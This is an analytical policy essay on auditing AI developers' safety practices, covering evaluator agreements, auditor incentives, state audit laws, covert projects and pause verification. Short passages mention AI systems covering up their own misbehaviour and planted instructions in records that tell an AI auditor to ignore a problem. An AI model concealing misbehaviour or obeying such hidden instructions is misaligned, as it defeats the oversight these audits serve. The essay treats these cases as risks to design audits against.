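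Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that the six-person team has company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted content.

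Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom so far. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, has a narrow task and needs approval to publish. Accenture's work is also at an early stage, and the company was still talking to Hugging Face.

METR's November reports on Anthropic came from a separate project that had begun before the resident team's, according to Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). They therefore do not show what the resident team can find, but they do show how redactions can limit a public audit. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and described what was missing. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and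 could help other developers go faster. A regulator could avoid this conflict by reading the full report in confidence, but there was no such arrangement here.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Their terms appear in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what staff tell it |
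| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by studying the inside of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms contain some useful protections. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

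The blogger nonetheless concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI restricts which employees they can talk to. The three dismissed researchers think these conditions make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader access in a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

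For detecting skimping, the choice of tasks matters even more than the restrictions. All four evaluators will study models, training or tests, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo could discover that a safeguard fails to detect a deceptive model, but it would have no particular reason to ask whether OpenAI had cut the safeguard's budget. METR's remit at Anthropic does include the company's practices. To expose skimping there, METR would have to compare the safety work Anthropic promised with staff time, approvals and computing logs, and Anthropic would have to let it publish any shortfall.

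## Choosing and paying the auditors

Audits deter skimping only if auditors report what they find. Suppose auditors visit the invented developer every year and find concealed skimping 80 per cent of the time, but report only half of what they find. They then report skimping 40 per cent of the time, which is just enough to deter the developer. If they report any less, even yearly audits won't deter it. Auditors have most reason to keep quiet when the company they inspect can choose, pay and dismiss them.

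### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires its own auditor, whose team visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when factories lose control over their auditors.

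Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. This happened even though the existing rules looked strict. Audit teams needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing a false report.

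The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the old rules. For the others, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
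4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors in 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, which presumably attracted less attention than a very clean result would have. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

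Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if the regulator learned how much they polluted.

Each plant got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if no one repeated the measurements. If auditors were not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still win them business, and if the fee were too low, an assigned auditor might not do the work.

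An AI audit is harder to repeat than a measurement of a chimney's emissions, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a reviewer approved a change carelessly. A second team would also need records that the developer could not have altered since the first audit.

Applied to the running example, the experiment's logic gives auditors a deterrence condition of their own. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $4 million a year from the invented developer and expects to keep the client for ten years if it overlooks skimping. Reporting the skimping would cost the firm $40 million. If the regulator repeats 20 per cent of audits and exposes a false report in 80 per cent of those, the firm's loss when exposed has to be at least

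40 / (0.2 × 0.8) = $250 million.

A small audit firm has far less than that to lose. Random assignment removes most of the temptation to be lenient, because leniency no longer wins future work. The developer could still offer a direct bribe, and even a large one could be worth paying, since exposure would cost it $2,000 million.

### Paying for violations or for vigilance

Gujarat's auditors earned more for accurate readings whether or not a plant was breaking the law. Paying auditors only for the violations they catch could be self-defeating, though a government might think it cheaper. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use a mathematical model to explain why.

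In a regulatory market, which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019, the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every developer has to hire one to show that it meets the targets. In a model of this market, each regulator first chooses its quality. A high-quality regulator costs one unit more to run and detects an unsafe developer 60 per cent of the time, while a low-quality regulator never detects one.

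Developers see this choice before they decide how to behave. Some are always safe, some never are, and some are safe only when they face a high-quality regulator. A developer that gets caught usually has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one. Over time, regulators and developers copy whichever strategies have earned the most.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. A "bounty incentive" pays only for catching unsafe developers. A "vigilant incentive" always pays, but the government takes the money back if the regulator missed a violation. With a payment of 1.2 units, regulators earn the following:

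| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a high-quality regulator earns least when developers see that it is good at its job and behave safely, because it then has no violations to catch and cannot recover the cost of its staff and tools. A larger bounty doesn't help. At 2 units, a high-quality regulator would earn 0.2 while developers were unsafe, but would lose 1 once they became safe. Regulators therefore stop investing, and developers go back to skimping on safety.

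Bova and colleagues add that bounties give regulators a reason to invent or exaggerate violations. Rating regulators by how many violations they find could have the same effects as a cash bounty.

The vigilant incentive rewards a high-quality regulator for deterring violations as well as for catching them. If w is the payment, q is the extra cost of high quality and b is the chance that a low-quality regulator detects an unsafe developer, high quality pays when

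w > q / (1 − b²).

The square appears because developers compete in pairs, and a regulator keeps its payment only if it catches every unsafe developer in the pair. w has to exceed 1 if low-quality regulators detect no unsafe developers, and 1.33 if they detect half of them.

The result depends on several other conditions. High-quality inspection has to be good enough to change developers' behaviour, and developers have to know which quality of inspection they face. The government must be able to make developers hire a regulator and to slow down developers that get caught. It also has to discover the violations that regulators miss, so that it knows which regulators' payments to take back. Bova and colleagues assume it can, and acknowledge that this requires the government to monitor developers independently.

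This last condition could be expensive to relax. Suppose a private auditor can give the invented developer either a deep yearly audit or a superficial one, with the same costs and hit rates as before ($20 million and 0.8, or $2 million and 0.1). The developer will comply under the deep audit and skimp under the superficial one. If the government later discovers a fraction m of the missed cases, the deep audit is more profitable for the auditor when

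w − 20 > w × (1 − 0.9m) − 2, or w > 20 / m.

The government has to pay the auditor slightly more than the audit's $20 million cost if it discovers every missed case, and more than $80 million if it discovers only a quarter of them. It could instead pay $25 million and hold a deposit of more than $55 million, which the auditor would lose along with its fee if the government discovered a missed case. Few new audit firms could raise that much.

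A government that could discover a third of the cases the superficial audit misses, in time to punish the developer, would not need the deep audit for deterrence. The superficial audit and the government's own discoveries would together detect skimping with probability 0.1 + 0.9/3 = 0.4. Vigilant payments are therefore most useful when public monitoring is too weak to deter skimping but strong enough to expose a careless auditor fairly often.

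Even then, if developers become safe out of habit and no longer respond to the regulators' quality, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2. Regulators then cut back on quality, and eventually some developers notice and start skimping on safety again. In the model, some low-quality regulators and unsafe developers always remain.

### The cost of over-regulation

Bova and colleagues also worry about over-regulation, which means slowing developers down when society would gain more from faster progress than it would lose from accidents. Larger payments and better detection deter more unsafe work, but they also lead regulators to punish developers whose risks are worth taking. At the model's usual settings, a detection rate of about 0.6 best balances deterring unsafe work against avoiding over-regulation.

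In the model, a government inspector with the same detection rate would reduce risk more, because it would always invest in quality. But it would also keep punishing developers even where society preferred faster development. Private regulators stop investing when they can neither deter unsafe work nor catch enough of it to keep their payments. Bova and colleagues regard this as a useful failsafe, because nobody knows in advance how dangerous a new technology is.

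The usefulness of a failsafe that switches regulation off depends on who suffers from a disaster. The basic model of Bova and colleagues, like the race model of Han and colleagues that it builds on, leaves out harm to outsiders. If skipping precautions makes development four times as fast, society in the model prefers unsafe work even when the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. When Bova and colleagues add harm to outsiders equal to 20 per cent of the benefit of getting the new technology as soon as possible, regulatory markets improve welfare much more. With large enough harm, over-regulation is no longer an important concern. Such a failsafe is hard to recommend for a technology that could kill people who never agreed to the risk.

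### Who should choose the auditor

Current proposals give the choice of auditor to different parties.

| Auditor | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it loses by missing skimping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifier | The developer | The developer | Possibly its licence |
| Assigned verifier | The government | Developers, through a common fund | Possibly its accreditation |
| Public body | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Public trust |
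| Insurer | The developer, among willing insurers | The developer, through premiums | The claims it has to pay |

Licensed verifiers do the auditing in Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets and in Ball's private certification scheme. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* sets out the case for them before criticising it. The case is that government agencies understand advanced AI less well than its developers do and fixed rules soon go out of date, while private verifiers are closer to the technology and competition pushes them to improve their methods. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme for up to five verifiers.

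The main objection is that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers, who could then compete by being lenient. A developer that can choose its verifier needs to find only one that is lenient. Bova and colleagues nevertheless think a market with many private regulators is harder to corrupt than a single agency, because a developer would have to collude with most of the regulators it might work with. A regulator could at least watch what verifiers charge. If a deep audit costs $20 million to perform and verifiers sell audits for $5 million, they are probably skipping much of the work, as Gujarat's auditors did.

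In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a gradual move towards having the government assign auditors. At first, government examiners would do all the audits, because there is no healthy market of private verifiers yet. Once the government certified that enough accredited verifiers existed for a particular kind of risk, a verifier chosen by the developer would do a second examination alongside the government's. In the last phase, two verifiers would examine each developer, one that it chose and one that the government assigned. The government would still do a share of the examinations, and it alone would judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate.

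The best argument for assigning verifiers is that an assigned verifier cannot win the next contract by pleasing the developer. Pairing it with a verifier the developer chooses also exposes leniency, since under ARI's plan any marked difference between the two reports would prompt a review. Suppose the chosen verifier has a hit rate of 0.3 and the assigned one 0.8. If they work independently, their combined hit rate is 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86. The chosen verifier raises the hit rate by only 0.06, but a long run of clean reports that the assigned verifier contradicts would be good evidence that the chosen one is lenient.

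ARI would also send all fees through a fund that the regulator administers, rotate verifiers, restrict job moves between verifiers and developers, and cap the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from one developer. With only six large developers, a cap set too low could exclude verifiers that do no other work. If such a verifier had three clients paying equal fees, it would get a third of its revenue from each, so a cap of 25 per cent would exclude it.

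The main objection to assignment is that the government could misuse it. ARI itself complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents model releases under unspecified criteria. An administration could send a friendly verifier to a company it favours and a hostile one to a critic. A lottery among qualified verifiers, like the one in Gujarat, would remove most of this discretion.

Public bodies could do the most sensitive tests themselves. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may depend on knowledge that a government would not want to share with several competing firms. Public examiners also do not need to win the developer's business. ARI recommends a standing team assigned to each developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest American banks, and separate teams to test the models. It wants public examiners to do some of the work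 permanently so that they can reproduce private verifiers' results.

The main difficulty with using public examiners is capacity. CAISI's yearly budget of $10 million would pay for half of one deep audit. ARI expects that the government could maintain enough expertise but probably not enough staff to examine every developer continuously. Public examiners can also become too close to the companies. Bova and colleagues point out that the people qualified to regulate an industry are often those qualified to work in it, and that they may share its view of the risks.

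AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance to verifiers that developers hire, and Weil also favours such insurance. An insurer that accepted a careless developer to win its business would have to pay for the accidents, so it would have reason to send good inspectors and charge developers more if their safety work was poor.

However, an insurer can lose no more than the policy covers. In the earlier tax example, skimping adds 1 in 5,000 to the yearly chance of a $10 trillion accident. If the policy pays at most $10 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $2 million a year, and it would not spend $20 million on a deep audit to avoid that loss. Insurers are better suited to smaller and more frequent accidents. If skimping also added 1 in 50 to the yearly chance of a $2 billion claim, the expected loss from those claims would be $40 million a year, and the audit would be worth its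 cost. A government that relied on insurers would still need someone else to look for dangers that could bankrupt the insurers.

### Audit duties now in law

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

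The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days. State officials also receive the results, which makes bad results harder to hide than if only the board received them.

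The Illinois audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. ARI calls this compliance assurance and distinguishes it from adequacy assurance, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. A developer with a vague framework could therefore pass an honest audit. Each developer also hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old rules.

California took a different approach in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 creates an official designation for expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and the procedures for suspending an organization. Developers may pay these auditors at reasonable market rates, but payment may not depend on the assessment's result.

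SB 813 does not require any developer to undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the announcement from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. AI Frontiers reports that a bill to shield certified developers from tort liability failed, and the enacted version of SB 813 has no such shield. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

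AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the rules:

- An auditor may not have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one.
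- It may not audit its own work.
- It may not assign anyone who had a responsible role in the audited work at the developer during the previous 12 months.
- Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the developer while they are taking part in the audit.

An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from working for the developer for 12 months after the audit. Under the enacted version, an auditor can accept a job there as soon as the audit ends, so a lenient report could still help the auditor's career.

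The auditor must give its report to the developer, keep the supporting documents for ten years and state what it could not examine. The state agency may investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register. But AB 1405 does not require the agency to repeat a random sample of audits, and neither Californian law assigns auditors or pools their fees. In Gujarat, 29 per cent of audits contained false readings even though auditors were certified, rotated and could be removed. Large American audit firms may have more reputation to lose than those in Gujarat, but the Californian rules rely heavily on that reputation. If the agency's power to write regulations extends that far, it could improve the rules cheaply by introducing random re-checks.

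### AI systems as auditors

Christiano suggested that AI systems could oversee AI projects. The main advantage of AI auditors is that they can read far more than people can. In the earlier sampling example, human auditors had to examine 1,600 of the developer's 100,000 yearly approvals to have an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one of 100 neglected changes, and they would find 1.6 on average.

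An AI auditor could read all 100,000 approvals. If it recognises 70 per cent of the neglected changes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it will flag 70 real cases and 999 false ones. People would then have to examine 1,069 approvals, fewer than in the random sample, and could find 70 neglected changes instead of one or two. The flags alone could not support a penalty, because only about 7 per cent are correct.

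The calculation assumes that the developer cannot prepare for the AI auditor. A developer with a copy of the same system could test falsified records on it until they passed. The developer could also hide instructions in the records that tell the AI to ignore a problem. The most capable auditing model may come from the company under audit, or from a competitor with its own reasons to find fault. METR has also warned that AI systems have begun to cover up their own misbehaviour, which is another reason not to let a model audit its own work.

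Using two AI auditors helps only if they make different mistakes. If each misses 20 per cent of cases independently, both will miss only 4 per cent. If two verifiers rent the same model, they may both miss the same 20 per cent, and their agreement will give the regulator false confidence.

The regulator can check an AI auditor much as the engineers in Gujarat checked human ones. It can also plant violations in the records and count how many the system reports. If the system finds 35 out of 50, its hit rate on violations of that kind is probably between 57 and 83 per cent. A good score would not show that the system could detect a new method of concealment, and a system that recognised the planted cases might check them more carefully than real ones. So human auditors still have to re-examine some of the records the AI has passed.

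Someone also has to bear the consequences when the AI is wrong. Both Californian laws define an auditor as a person or an organisation, so an audit firm cannot pass its duties to its software. The firm has to sign the report, and it could lose its registration if it breaks the rules. But a firm that earns the same fee however accurate its audit is may be tempted to replace expensive experts with a cheap model that finds little. Paying for accuracy, or taking back the fee after a missed violation, would give the firm a reason to choose a better model and keep enough people to check it.

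## Projects that hide or move abroad

Even honest, well-paid auditors can inspect only the projects that a regulator knows about and the law covers. A developer could move to a country with laxer rules or run a project in secret. If either option cost less than g, developers could avoid the taxes and penalties at home and still gain from skimping on safety. Christiano expected both to be expensive.

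### Moving to a lax country

Christiano thought that places tolerating unsafe AI, together with black markets, might hold only a few per cent of the world's population. Projects there would have fewer customers and suppliers and smaller economies of scale, which could easily outweigh a 1 per cent efficiency advantage from skimping on safety. He also expected lax governments to give in quickly to international pressure if they gained only a fraction of a per cent of total output. Other countries could easily pay them to stop, and any that refused would be too weak militarily to hold out.

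Suppose a country produces 2 per cent of the world's output, and hosting unsafe projects makes it 1 per cent more productive. It gains 0.02 per cent of world output, and the other countries could compensate it for giving up that gain by paying about 0.02 per cent of their own output. If unsafe AI made the country ten times as productive, it would gain 18 per cent of current world output, and nobody is likely to pay that much. In the Arbital essay, Christiano says he would be surprised if international politics could block AI systems many times as efficient as the safe ones, and he compares the task to nuclear disarmament.

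Payments also give other countries a reason to relax their own rules and ask for money too. Closing markets to unsafe products avoids this problem. In the earlier example, losing access to the European Union market for six months would cost the hypothetical developer $1,000 million, as much as it gains by skimping. For this to work, governments have to apply the standard to every AI product sold in their markets, wherever the developer is based.

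Lost sales are a weaker deterrent when an early release decides who will lead the industry. In the earlier example of such a race, g rose to $11.4 billion, while the developer's yearly profit was $8 billion at a 40 per cent margin. The developer could give up every customer for a year and still gain more than it lost, provided it could sell to them again afterwards. A project that uses its AI only for its own research has no customers to lose.

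### The price of computing power without a lawful supplier

A secret project needs chips, and prices in China give a rough idea of how much more they cost without a lawful supplier. The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that Nvidia's B300 servers were selling in China for about $1 million each, against a US list price of about $550,000. The Chinese price had risen from 4 million yuan to 7 million since late 2025. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* attributes the rise partly to a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand. Many Chinese technology companies also avoid holding the servers on their own books because they fear US sanctions. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* reports a wider gap, with prices of about $1.1 million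 in China and $400,000 in the United States.

The $200 million that the invented developer spends on concealment would cover the extra cost of about 440 servers at the April prices, or about 290 at TechSpot's prices. Hiding a large computing cluster could therefore cost far more than the running example assumes, at least in the year of purchase.

These prices are only loosely comparable to the cost of hiding skimping. The buyers are evading American rules, whereas a project hiding from its own government would also have to conceal its staff and electricity use. Substitutes can also make chips cheaper. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reports that some of China's biggest technology companies are rushing to buy Huawei's chips instead. It adds that Nvidia's chief executive has argued that China's plentiful green energy would let companies make do with more, less efficient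 chips. A project that moves to a country with its own chip industry and cheap power can therefore operate much more comfortably than Christiano had in mind.

Secrecy also limits a project's size. In one branch of the *AI 2040* scenario, a covert project has computing power equal to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at that time and uses roughly half of that for AI research. The covert project makes slow progress because it has only about one two-hundredth of the computing power that everyone else uses for research.

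### Copies with the oversight removed

Dai's objection about the configuration file concerned a project that copies a safe AI and removes the checks, so it needs to build very little. In a competitive world, he expected the owner of such a copy to tell it to build a more powerful successor, perhaps one based on a crude model of the owner's ethics. The owner might also approve a series of "improvements" that eventually subverted the owner's wishes. Dai did not see how compulsory oversight could prevent this if many people had access to the design.

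Christiano answered that people have a strong incentive to do this only if the result is much more productive. He was not especially worried about somebody building an AI very different from everyone else's, unless the rest of the world was using a badly handicapped design.

The size of the copied project helps explain his answer. Suppose it runs on 1,000 chips while a legal developer runs the same model on a million. If removing the checks makes the copy 1 per cent more efficient, it still produces only about 0.1 per cent as much as the legal developer. If the copy becomes ten times as efficient, it produces 1 per cent as much, and by Christiano's estimate a tenfold advantage would multiply its relative influence at least thirtyfold in a decade.

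His answer works less well for people who want to do harm. Someone who removes a filter to get help with an attack benefits from that help, even if removing the filter saves no money. A small project could therefore be dangerous without overtaking any other project.

Copying is easiest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can then download the model and run it without the developer's monitoring, and no regulator can recall it. To have much effect, a tax or an audit must therefore apply before the developer publishes the weights.

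Thieves may also obtain unpublished models. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers AI companies' security unlikely to withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. He suggests that better security and secrecy about methods might keep outsiders several months behind the most advanced developers. That would delay covert projects at first but give no lasting assurance that they had not advanced.

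### Finding hidden data centres

A regulator looking for a secret project has to find the data centre, but it doesn't have to work out whether reviewers were careless, because running an undeclared data centre would itself be an offence.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a data centre can be before inspectors can no longer find it. They conclude that facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody deliberately hides them. A facility of that size draws about 10 megawatts of electricity and gives off as much heat. It needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a fairly small building and shows up in satellite images.

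Detection becomes much harder below that size. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same type of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 has no distinctive outward sign. There are also more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A team of inspectors that could visit 1,325 sites in two years would need about 45 years to visit 30,000.

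The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on a single study from 2025, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The study therefore provides little evidence of where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it shows only that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents. More effort might reveal smaller facilities, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than open researchers.

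Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They describe this part of their analysis as very uncertain.

Sales records give a rough upper limit on the number of chips that hidden projects could have. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is about 5 per cent of the total, enough for a hundred facilities of 10,000 chips each. Most of the missing chips probably belong to ordinary businesses, but investigators could not confirm that from the records alone.

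Dangerous projects also need less computing power as methods improve. Suppose a project needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today and better methods halve that number every year. After a little over three years it needs 10,000, and after less than seven it needs 1,000. A government that relied on satellites would gradually lose sight of such projects even if its satellites were as good as ever. Better hardware makes the projects even harder to spot, because the same computing power fits into a smaller building.

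### Finding hidden research

Some research into better methods needs very few chips. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. He cites an analysis of the new techniques behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

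A technique that works in a small experiment often fails in a large model, so researchers have to test promising ideas with much more computing power, which makes their work easier to detect. If a covert group rents a large, monitored cluster to run these tests, inspectors can review the group's training code for undeclared methods. This review can keep the discovery off the largest clusters, but the group could still use it on hidden chips.

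Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research, including interviews, search warrants, automated code reviews and sting operations. For secret projects, he considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective. Several of his other measures have worked, or at least existed, in other fields. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any facility in another member country at short notice, and that country has no right to refuse. No member has used this power, so a right to inspect may not deter much on its own.

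Outlawing the research would reduce it even where inspectors could not see it. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls this speculative. The people who can advance the most capable systems probably number in the tens of thousands, and many of them would not risk prison.

Automation could make secret projects harder to detect. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project no longer has to recruit rare experts, any of whom might report it. It needs only a capable model and chips to run it on. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, so inspectors could watch declared systems very closely. They would still miss a copy running on undeclared hardware. Secret data centres are therefore the hardest problem in his analysis, and he is uncertain how easily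 countries could verify restrictions on research.

A project could also spread its training over many sites, each too small to attract attention. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of detection methods would be highly likely to expose such an operation. Using more sites increases the risk of discovery. If each site had an independent 5 per cent chance of being discovered in a year, a project with 20 sites would have a 64 per cent chance of having at least one discovered (1 − 0.95^20), and that could lead inspectors to the others. But sites that share a cover story may all escape discovery for the same reason. MIRI also has an interest in showing that countries could enforce the agreement its researchers drafted.

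Evaluators who test a released model may find it suspiciously capable, which would suggest that the developer had done undeclared research. This test doesn't cover models used only inside a company. Inspectors can still learn about those models from computing logs and staff at a declared company, but they have neither source at an undeclared one.

### How long a pause can last

A government that fears secret work in another country has to decide how much monitoring it needs before it will restrain its own developers. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to stop making their AI more capable while continuing safety research. The leader starts six months ahead of the follower.

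If the follower cheated from the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. It would take longer than six months because the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas, and it has less left to copy as it catches up. Gan uses the term "response window" for the time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond by starting to race again.

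Each country values the possible outcomes as follows, before it pays for monitoring:

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other country finds out too late | 3.2 |
| Both countries keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other country advances | 0.6 |

A cheat whose rival finds out in time ends up in a race worth 1.0. If P is the chance of this, cheating does not pay when

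P × 1.0 + (1 − P) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5, or P ≥ 0.7 / 2.2 = 0.32.

A 32 per cent chance of detection is therefore enough to deter either country.

Both countries must also want to join. The agreement is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. Gan measures the intensity of monitoring by m, the average number of times a month that it would expose a country that was cheating. The chance of exposure within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), and each country pays 27 × m. This gives two conditions:

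- to deter cheating, m must be at least 0.383 / w;
- to make the agreement worth joining, m must be at most 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556.

Both can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months long.

The window shrinks during the pause because the countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause is as far behind as it was at the start, but it has four times the computing power, so it catches up sooner.

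| Months since the pause began | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed, m | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 after 18.9 months. More monitoring could still deter cheating then, but it would cost each country more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. If the leader took two months to restart its own programme after discovering the cheating, the agreement could last only until month 10.9. If both countries also committed to the same amount of safety research, it could last until month 25.5, because cooperation would be safer and cheating less tempting.

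The agreement is harder to sustain between countries that are more alike. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which the countries would not pay for.

Most of these numbers come from assumptions. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and chose the cost of monitoring and the countries' values himself. He says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. In the example, survival is worth 1 to each country and sole control of advanced AI is worth another 4. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, the detection chance needed for deterrence would rise from 32 to 50 per cent under the same formulas.

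Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause costs the leader its strategic position. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but after the pause ends the leader still reaches the final level of capability first. The example therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. It also leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

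The leader's threat to resume racing may not be believable either. The example assumes that a race has a 40 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. If the chance were 80 per cent, as in Gan's simulation of a full-speed race, a leader that discovered cheating at the start would rather keep waiting than race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable at month 6.1, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

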